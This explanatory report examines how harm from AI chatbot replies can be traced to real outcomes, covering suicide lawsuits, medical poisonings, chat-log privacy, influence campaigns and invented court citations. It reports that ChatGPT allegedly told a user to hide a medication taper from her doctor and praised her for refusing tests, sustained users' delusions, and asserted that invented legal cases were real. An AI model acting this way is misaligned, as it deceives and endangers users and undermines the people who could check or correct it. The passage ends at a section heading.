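In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiff must prove that the conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

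Liability is harder to prove in suicide cases because courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve others of legal responsibility. Families therefore stress that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. A California statute cited in the Carrier complaint prevents developers such as OpenAI from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

In cases about drugs and chemicals, it is often impossible to trace one person's illness to one exposure, so courts look at statistics. Let RR, the relative risk, be the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. Under simple assumptions, the chance that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness is

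(RR − 1) / RR.

The probability that an exposure caused a given exposed person's death is above one half only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. No reliable estimate of the relative risk exists for chatbots and suicide. If it were 1.1, the exposure would account for about one in eleven suicides among exposed people, and statistics alone could not prove any single case.

Chat logs give the families a record of what the person read and how they replied, and plaintiffs in chemical cases rarely have comparable evidence. If a user announces a plan, receives encouragement and then acts, a jury could reasonably infer that the encouragement contributed. But the log cannot show what the user would have done if ChatGPT had answered well, or if they had never used it. Jurors would judge that question carefully after hearing both sides, though knowing that the user had died could influence them.

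### Who can sue

Under California law, close relatives can sue for wrongful death, and whoever inherits the dead person's claims can sue for the harm that person suffered before death. If someone dies with no close family, there may therefore be nobody to bring a lawsuit. The relatives also have to know about the conversations. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if the Raines had not searched Adam's devices.

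Families outside the United States face more obstacles. The Lebanese police investigated Mathias Habib's devices, and his parents told The San Francisco Focal that they received no information for three months. They eventually reached American lawyers, but many families in the same position probably never do. Lawyers also choose cases they think they can win, which favours cases with young users, long chat logs and shocking replies. A death after a few ambiguous messages is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

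State governments can sue without a bereaved relative as plaintiff. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The attorneys general mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The suits describe cases of harm, but a state might be able to prove that a safety claim was misleading without proving that a particular reply caused a particular death.

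### How many suicides to expect anyway

OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, the expected number of deaths would be

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

or nearly 200 a day, even if AI had no effect. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. Their families could find distressing conversations whether or not the replies had made any difference.

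A count of 33 lawsuits cannot show whether there were more deaths than expected. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, there would be 720 extra deaths a year, about 22 for every lawsuit in the California proceeding. There could still be 33 lawsuits if it lowered the rate by 1%, which would mean 720 fewer deaths a year, because people don't sue over deaths that good replies prevented.

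The figure of 72,000 is rough because users differ from the general population. They are younger on average, they need internet access, and OpenAI does not allow children under 13. Suicide rates vary widely by age, sex and country. In the United States the rate is about 14 per 100,000. The plaintiffs' lawyers put the number of weekly users there at 67.7 million in the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court order, which implies about 9,500 expected deaths a year among American users. People in distress may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would raise the rate among users even if the chatbot caused no deaths. The expected worldwide total would be 48,000 if the true rate is 6 per 100,000, and 112,000 if it is 14.

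### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million, or a third, would be mistakes.

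These people far outnumber those who die. An annual total of 72,000 deaths is about 1,400 a week. Even if everyone who died in a given week had shown signs of planning to ChatGPT that same week, they would be about 1 in 870 of the 1.2 million users who did. If OpenAI called the police about all 1.2 million, almost every call would concern someone who was not about to die. Offering support to all of them still makes sense, because a person who is thinking about suicide needs help even if they would have survived the week.

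The scale also explains why human review is difficult. At five minutes per user, reviewing 1.2 million people a week would take 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 2,500 reviewers. Reviewers cannot look closely at everyone, so OpenAI still has to use automated labels to choose which users they review. But it could review the most serious cases first, so the scale does not excuse ignoring a user with hundreds of flagged messages.

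Experts often disagree about what a good reply would be. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of comparisons. In court, each side will be able to find a qualified expert to support its view of many disputed replies, though probably not of the worst ones.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could compare the chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar people who did not. Such a study would be fairly quick, but separating cause from effect would be hard, because despair can lead people to chatbots. Adjusting for earlier diagnoses and hospital visits would help, but people often tell chatbots things that are not in their medical records.

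A randomised comparison would be more convincing. Giving some users a chatbot that researchers believe is dangerous would be wrong, but when OpenAI introduces a safeguard that it cannot give to everyone at once, it could choose at random who gets it first. Researchers could then compare deaths and hospital visits in the two groups. Random assignment should give the groups the same base rate, so differences between users and the general population would not matter.

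The main obstacle is size. If p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. To distinguish 9 deaths per 100,000 from 9.9, a difference of 10%, it would need about 18 million people per group for a year. For a difference of 50%, about 870,000 would be enough. Few medical trials come close to 18 million, but OpenAI could reach that number with less than 5% of its users. Hospital visits for self-harm are much more common than deaths. If they were 20 times as common, the same 10% difference would require about 900,000 people per group. The researchers would still need permission to match ChatGPT accounts to hospital and death records, and OpenAI does not know the real name of every user.

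## Medical harm and the missing chat log: privacy limits on linkage

In August 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* described a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. His doctors could measure the harm precisely, but they never saw his conversation with ChatGPT.

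According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the man arrived at the emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. A blood test showed an unusually high chloride level, because the test can register bromide as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks.

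The doctors learned about ChatGPT only because the patient became well enough to tell them. At first he reported taking no medication or supplements. Later he explained that he had read about the dangers of salt, found advice only on cutting down sodium, and decided to try eliminating chloride instead. He had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought the substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

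The right harm label depends on what the patient asked. If he asked for something to put on his food and ChatGPT suggested bromide, the reply was dangerous. If he asked a general chemistry question, the reply may have been accurate and lacked only a warning. ChatGPT may also have warned him. The hospital record is consistent with all of these possibilities, but retellings can omit this uncertainty. Alberta Doctors' Digest, a magazine for physicians, states as fact that ChatGPT suggested bromide as a substitute for table salt.

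When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. The doctors did not have the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had it, but the journal did not name the patient, so the company had no obvious way to find his account.

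### Why asking again does not recover the reply

The doctors judged from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors acknowledged that they could never be certain what the man had read.

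A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token at random from a list of weighted options. The probability of a whole reply y is

P(y | c, m) = P(y₁ | c, m) × P(y₂ | y₁, c, m) × …

Here m is the model version and c is everything the model receives before it replies, including the user's earlier messages and the company's hidden instructions. Even if each token in a 200-token reply had a 90% chance of appearing again, the chance of getting the identical reply would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion.

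The advice in a reply matters more than its exact wording, and two replies can give the same advice in different words. The bigger difficulty is that nobody but the man knows his exact messages (c), and the doctors could only narrow the model (m) down to two versions. Removing the randomness would not help, because reproducing the reply would still require those messages even if the model always chose the most likely token.

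The doctors' test shows that version 3.5 could mention bromide without a health warning. A developer could ask the question 1,000 times in various wordings. If 30 replies recommended bromide for food, that would be a good reason to change the model, regardless of what the man in the hospital had read.

### Bowen Wan's messages

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days* reports that her parents found her conversations with ChatGPT in her account. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 27 October. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages.

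According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Don't Tell Your Doctor*, GPT-4o drew up a schedule in January 2026 that cut the patient's daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. Before a medical appointment, ChatGPT allegedly told her, "Do not mention Lam reduction plan." She declined a blood test that could have revealed the falling dose, and the family says ChatGPT praised her for it. When she reported confusion and lost time, it allegedly told her these were signs that her brain was adjusting.

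She sent her last message, about pain in her head, at about 8.01 pm on 11 February, and the complaint dates her death to about 12 February. The medical examiner attributed it to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The lamotrigine level in her blood was about one-fifth of the therapeutic minimum.

No court has tested the family's claims, but a reviewer with the transcript can check the quotations and label the replies. The transcript also contains evidence for OpenAI's side. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports, citing the Times, that ChatGPT occasionally told the woman to talk to her doctors and trust them, though it usually did not.

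The drug level makes it much more likely that the taper contributed to her death. About 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies of SUDEP each year, which is roughly 1 in 15,000 over 25 days. Wan's risk was probably several times higher, because frequent seizures raise it. Some ChatGPT users will die of SUDEP by coincidence soon after discussing their medication with it, but few of them will have recently stopped a drug that was working, and stopping such a drug is itself dangerous.

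Whether ChatGPT caused the taper is a separate question. The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, which carries the Times investigation, reports that Wan's father knew she had at times adjusted her own medication because of side effects, so she might have reduced this drug without a chatbot. However, the Times counted at least 158 occasions when she told ChatGPT she was concerned about the reduction. A different reply on any of those occasions might have changed her mind, which is good evidence that the replies mattered. Nobody could have learned about these exchanges from the hospital record or the medical examiner.

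The family's lawyers also challenge the policy behind the replies, as the Raines' lawyers do. According to IBTimes UK, they point out that OpenAI's Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text but lets users override its guidance on regulated medical advice.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died, and the lawsuit came eight and a half months later. By then it was too late to correct that model, but the messages could still improve tests of later models.

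### What linkage needs

Another common problem is a transcript without an outcome. For Fowler's article *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, a doctor scored a dozen real health conversations that Fowler had selected from a collection of 47,000. The scores are harm labels, with no outcomes to check them against.

To connect a reply to a medical outcome, an investigator needs several pieces of information, and each is easy to lose.

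| What linkage needs | What it establishes | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The patient is the person who used the account | Shared accounts, false names, use without an account |
| Time | The reply came before the harm | Vague memories, records with the dates taken out |
| Model version | Which model needs correcting | Automatic switching between models, screenshots that omit the version |
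| Full conversation | What the person asked and what they read | Deletion, temporary chats, short retention, zero-retention contracts |
| Health or police record | What happened to the person | Medical confidentiality, data protection law, a death nobody investigates |

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and does the same with temporary chats, which never appear in a user's history. Harm can easily take longer than that to appear. If the man in the bromide case had deleted his chat when he changed his diet, OpenAI would probably have erased it about two months before he reached hospital.

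Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts or the model's replies. If a health app uses OpenAI's model on these terms, only the app's maker can have the transcript, and an injured user may not know which company to ask.

Many people also use their right to have data deleted. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 739,248 of them, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances and bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. It treats health data as especially sensitive but makes some allowance for research. Hospitals also have a duty of confidentiality, so a doctor generally cannot send OpenAI a patient's name to ask what ChatGPT told the patient.

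However, the patient can usually get the conversation. OpenAI received more than 1.6 million requests from users for their own data in 2024 and completed nearly all of them, in less than 72 hours on average. A patient who still has the chat can show it to the doctor on a phone.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) were able to read the patient's chat logs in a case of psychosis at the University of California, San Francisco. The patient, a 26-year-old woman, had come to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged her delusions. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, so the logs could not establish how much the chatbot contributed to her psychosis.

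Doctors have to ask patients about AI use before they can link a harm to a chat log. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, says that clinicians who don't ask patients about AI are "flying blind". A routine question would take little effort and would catch cases before the patient deletes the chat, but it would not help with patients who die before anyone can ask.

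### Court orders

The largest effort to preserve chats came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers worried that users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

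The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and to many business customers, but not to those with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that it had promised users their deleted chats would disappear. Its duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

For a few months, OpenAI kept chats that users believed they had erased. This added almost nothing to the medical evidence, because OpenAI restricted the logs to use in the lawsuit and a hospital could not search them for a patient's conversation.

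In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that identified users. A second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care. If the same share holds for conversations, about a million of the 20 million concern health. Doctors could learn a lot from them about the quality of ChatGPT's advice, but the lawyers may use them only for the case. Even with access, nobody could match the conversations to hospital records, because OpenAI had to remove the identifying information.

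A court order for one person's data is more useful because it can cover a named account and a short period. OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, and it promises to notify users before disclosing their data when the law allows. But a family has to find a lawyer before the company deletes the conversation, and the lawyer has to know that the conversation exists.

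### Government requests

Police and other agencies can also demand records. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The requests are increasing quickly. The table combines OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page with the late 2024 and late 2025 editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. "Content" means material such as conversations, and "non-content" means account information.

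| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for users' content rose elevenfold in 18 months, but they still affect very few users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, out of hundreds of millions. It also refuses some officials' requests, including British Columbia's request for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's records.

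Police usually request chats because they suspect a crime. They had no obvious reason to investigate a man who had poisoned himself by mistake, so his conversation would not appear in these figures. Investigators may also keep what they find secret for years. Government requests can therefore provide excellent evidence about a few violent or criminal cases, but very little about bad medical advice.

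US law gives investigators a power that doctors lack. According to Anthropic's account of government requests, an agency can ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, without the company having to disclose it yet. This keeps the data from being deleted while the agency seeks a court's permission.

### Donated conversations

Users can also give their chats to researchers. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals linked to chatbots, according to Mills Rodrigo. Researchers who drew partly on the project's material analysed nearly 400,000 messages from just 19 people. They found that the user often introduced a delusion and the chatbot then helped to sustain it.

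Donation respects the user's wishes and usually comes with a personal account of what happened, so researchers get both the chat log and the outcome. They can also interview donors. The main weakness is selection, which Brisson acknowledges. People donate because something went wrong, and those who died or still believe the delusion are unlikely to be included unless a relative donates for them.

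Without a comparison group, even a clear pattern is hard to interpret. Brisson estimates that about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion began with someone seeking therapy. That small share doesn't show that therapy is a fairly safe use, because therapy may also be rare among conversations overall. If only 2% of all conversations begin that way, therapy is 2.5 times as common among those that ended in delusion as among all conversations. If the true figure is 10%, it is half as common. To find out, researchers would need chat logs donated by a random sample of users, including those who came to no harm.

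ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, might make such a study easier. Users can connect their medical records and data from health apps, so the conversation and the outcome are in the same place. With a user's consent, researchers could check whether a hospital visit followed a particular reply. However, people who connect their records probably differ from other users in other ways. OpenAI also presents the service as a more private space, so using it for research without separate consent would breach users' trust.

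### Matching records without names

Researchers who study drugs or vaccines often join databases through privacy-preserving record linkage, in which each organisation encodes the details that identify patients before anyone compares the records. The same method might be used to link chatbot logs to medical records.

1. OpenAI and a group of hospitals choose details that both hold, such as name and date of birth.
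2. Each side converts the details into codes with the same secret key.
3. A separate organisation, without the key, compares the codes and gives each matching pair a random study number.
4. OpenAI supplies harm labels under those numbers, and the hospitals supply diagnoses.
5. Researchers compare diagnoses among people who did and did not receive replies with a given label.

The researchers would not need to see the chats. They could learn, for example, whether people who received medication advice labelled "harmful" went to hospital more often than similar people who asked similar questions. They could do the same comparison for replies labelled "acceptable". This is close to a direct test of harm labels, though researchers would still have to account for the possibility that people who ask risky questions are sicker to begin with.

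The codes have to allow for spelling mistakes. One method breaks a name into overlapping pairs of letters and encodes each pair. "Smith" and "Smyth" each produce six pairs, counting the blank at each end, and have four in common. Their similarity, measured by the Dice coefficient, is 2 × 4 / (6 + 6), or about 0.67. Researchers set a minimum score for a match.

Wrong matches are a serious problem when the outcome is rare. A 70-year span contains about 25,000 possible dates of birth, so among a million ChatGPT accounts, a patient would share a date of birth with about 40 account holders by chance. Also matching on a first name that one person in 100 has would cut this to 0.4, which is still too many if the patient never used ChatGPT. Full names and addresses would help, but OpenAI does not have them for every user. If a fifth of the matches are wrong, a real difference between the groups will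 look roughly a fifth smaller.

The method also does not fully protect privacy, despite its name. Someone who obtained the codes could guess the common names from how often each code appears. If no harm category covers salt substitutes, the researchers would also need to read the chats to understand why several people with bromide poisoning had used ChatGPT.

### Clio and other aggregate analysis

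Anthropic designed its analysis tool, Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024), so that staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. A language model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a summary of each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

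Clio can find uses that nobody had thought to look for, so it is good for discovering gaps in a set of harm categories. Its minimum group size makes it less useful for finding rare harms. If three people asked about replacing chloride in their food, Clio would hide their conversations or merge them into a larger group about diets, which would protect their privacy but also hide any dangerous reply they received.

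Aggregate analysis usually cannot show whether users later went to hospital either. It can detect an outcome only if the user returns and mentions it, and Sharma and colleagues relied on such mentions when they searched for signs of regret.

Even so, a company that hears of a case like the bromide poisoning could find out how widespread the fault was without finding the patient. It could search its stored conversations for questions about replacing chloride, count how often the model recommended bromide for food, and correct the model if it ever did. Only the company can run this search, so outsiders would have to trust its account of the result.

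### The dispute over access

Mills Rodrigo partly blames the "intentional opacity" of technology companies for how little is known about chatbots and mental health. The complaint is reasonable, because companies study their own logs and choose which findings to publish, while outside researchers rely on small donated collections. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to an OpenAI figure reported by IBTimes UK. A drug with that many users would normally undergo independent safety studies.

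The opposing argument is that keeping and linking intimate chats is itself a harm, and that it affects everyone whose chats a company keeps, not just the few people who are injured. A stored conversation about an abortion or an affair could leak, or reach a hostile spouse's lawyer through a subpoena. People who expect this may leave out facts that a chatbot needs to answer safely. In Katie Couric Media's *I Asked ChatGPT About Every Medical Problem I Had*, the writer blurred out personal identifiers such as a date of birth and turned off the use of chats for training. These precautions are sensible, but record linkage needs the identifiers that the writer hid.

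Removing names does not always protect people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chats contain longer and more personal accounts than search queries. The sample in the copyright case is less risky because OpenAI does not have to publish it, but it shows how a lawsuit can expose the conversations of people who are not involved in the dispute.

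OpenAI has interests on both sides of this argument. Altman has suggested that conversations with AI deserve something like the legal privilege that protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege could protect users from prosecutors and employers. But if OpenAI could invoke it against a user's family, the company could also keep evidence like Wan's messages out of court. A privilege that belonged to the user and passed to relatives after death would avoid much of that problem, though some people would not want their parents to read their chats.

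Letting patients freeze their own chat records, as investigators already can, would be a better way to preserve evidence of rare injuries than keeping every chat for years, because nearly all of those chats would be irrelevant. A doctor who suspected that a chatbot had contributed to a poisoning could help the patient ask the company to hold the conversation for 90 days. Once well, the patient could decide whether to share it. Relatives would need the same right when a patient has died. If the chat had been deleted, they would have to make the request within 30 days of the deletion, before the chat was permanently erased.

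## Outputs that can be traced in public: influence campaigns and false court citations

Some people publish what a chatbot writes for them, so outsiders can find the output without seeing the private chat or getting anyone's consent. Operators of covert influence campaigns post it on social media, and careless lawyers file it in court. The outcomes show that harm labels can overstate the harm of influence posts and understate the harm of legal answers. Many of the posts that OpenAI treated as abuse reached almost nobody, while legal answers that would pass most harm checks have led to fines for the lawyers who relied on them.

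### From a banned account to a public post

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate or political decisions that rely at least partly on covert activity. OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for this. Its investigators can see the text ChatGPT wrote, which outside researchers cannot, and search the web for the same words. A match connects an output to a public post with a date, an account name and often a view count.

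OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. A reviewer would probably have given all six tweets the same harm label, so the label could not have predicted which would spread.

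Matching can also expose parts of a campaign that ChatGPT did not write. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". The posts led investigators to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles they checked were copies of work published elsewhere. According to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership with the institute.

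Some outputs can be traced only in part. OpenAI knows what ChatGPT wrote for the Rybar user and which accounts posted it, but could not establish how the text reached those accounts.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI judges a campaign's reach on a scale that Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator. He reasoned that outsiders cannot measure a change in public opinion while a campaign is running. But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and researchers can observe its spread. They look for "breakout", when people outside the operation carry its message to a new audience.

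The examples for categories 1 and 6 come from Nimmo's paper, and the others are campaigns that OpenAI rated in 2025 and 2026.

| Category | How far the operation got | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | 15,000 tweets attacking Polish protesters in 2017, which stopped within hours |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | A Russian operation posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK |
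| 3 | Breakout on several platforms | The Rybar posts (high in the category) and the International Burke Institute (low) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles placed on news sites in Argentina and Africa |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack and leak of Democratic Party emails |

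A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign defended an alleged Russian cult leader, and its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. It reached category 4 because some regional news outlets published its articles. The Rybar posts stayed in category 3 but may well have had more readers.

The top category also includes some operations that achieved little. In 2016 Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people joined one side and about 60 the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts this in category 6, because an investigator who found the plan beforehand would have needed to act urgently. That makes sense for setting priorities, but it means a rating of 6 can be a judgment of risk, like a harm label.

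### Rule-breaking posts with few readers

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers the campaign in category 2. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos reached more people, with one getting 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them further or that the media had cited them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also found no meaningful breakout for a Chinese campaign against American data centres.

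These results do not make the labels wrong, because OpenAI prohibits covert deception whether or not it works, and the operators were clearly trying to deceive people. But in such cases the labels reflected the operators' intent rather than the effect of their posts, so a company that counted every banned post as a harm prevented would greatly overstate what its moderation had achieved.

One campaign shows some of what happened after a refusal, which is usually impossible to observe. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but the operators went ahead without its help on the plan. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

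The YouTube videos that investigators found from the campaign had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The refusal didn't prevent the campaign, though it may have made it less effective. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's advice would have won it a larger audience.

### The campaign that reached politicians

In October 2026 OpenAI reported its first category 5 campaign, a Russian operation in Latin America. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains how the campaign reached that level. The operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news outlet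 covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera.

This is a real political effect, but it is poor evidence about ChatGPT's outputs. The rating applies to the whole operation, in which the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors and AI-made fake material was a small part of the work. As in OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account, evidence that a user is dangerous does not prove that the model's replies were. A reviewer who saw only one of the internal reports might have taken it for ordinary office work.

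The reports were also unreliable. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI therefore needed public evidence, such as the Peruvian article, to check the operators' claims.

ChatGPT's text mattered more in an Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 articles, which OpenAI placed in category 4. The operation's social media comments typically drew only single- or double-digit views and likes. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

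Even here, publication can be weaker evidence than it seems. One of the outlets was Daily Kos, an American political site with a community section where anyone can post without prior review, so an article on the site was not necessarily approved by an editor.

### Reasons to doubt a low rating

A campaign may have failed because someone stopped it. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo warned against complacency but also argued that AI does little to solve an operator's main problem, getting credible distribution. Stop News supports his point about distribution. Its operators came back after OpenAI exposed them in 2024 and were active well into 2025, but still found no large audience.

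OpenAI also chooses which of the campaigns it detects to publish, and some it cannot detect. The Chinese user's reports mentioned locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, whose outputs OpenAI cannot see. Commercial interests may also affect what it publishes. OpenAI needs new data centres, so it stood to benefit from exposing a foreign campaign against them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference weak. The published ratings are therefore a poor guide to how influence campaigns perform in general.

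A campaign can also reach many people without persuading them. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. A tweet with 150,000 views has no effect by this standard if its readers already agreed with it. OpenAI's reports include no comparison group that could reveal such a change.

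View counts can also understate harm, because some campaigns need very few readers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that seek viral attention but misses those that work through personal relationships or by joining a community. It quotes Anthropic, which made a similar point in 2025 after finding fake personas run for paying clients. Harassment can also be harmful with a small audience. According to OpenAI, the Chinese user described spreading a false obituary of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. The number of views would be a poor measure of the harm to him or his family.

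Outsiders can at least correct some mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had added content without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to category 2. The researchers didn't need ChatGPT's logs to check the partnerships because the websites were public.

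### An invented case in a New York court

Lawyers in many countries support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. When a lawyer asks a chatbot for decisions that help a client, the chatbot may invent one with a plausible name, court and date, an error called a hallucination. The request is legitimate and the answer contains nothing violent, hateful or otherwise forbidden, so there is nothing for a harm check to flag. A rater who doesn't look up the citations may prefer the answer with the invented decision because it seems thorough.

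The first widely publicised example was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find court decisions that supported Mata's case. On 1 March 2023, Schwartz's firm filed a brief that cited several decisions that did not exist.

Avianca's lawyers told the judge two weeks later that they could not find the cases. The judge demanded copies, and Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz eventually admitted using ChatGPT and gave the court screenshots of its output stating that one of the invented cases was real. On 22 June the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

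Every step in this case is visible: ChatGPT's answer, the brief, the failed search and the fine. The process took 16 weeks. The case also shows that the answer was a missed harm, though the lawyers shared the blame because they could have looked up the cases themselves.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would teach other lawyers to be careful, and calls that assumption naive. False citations were still appearing in court three years later. In *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, a federal court in California sanctioned a lawyer on 6 May 2026 for citing one invented decision. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $1,000, complete further legal training, and send the ruling to the client and the bar.

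That case comes from a database kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The entry lists the AI tool only as "Implied", so a developer could not tell from it which model generated the fake decision, let alone what the lawyer had asked.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

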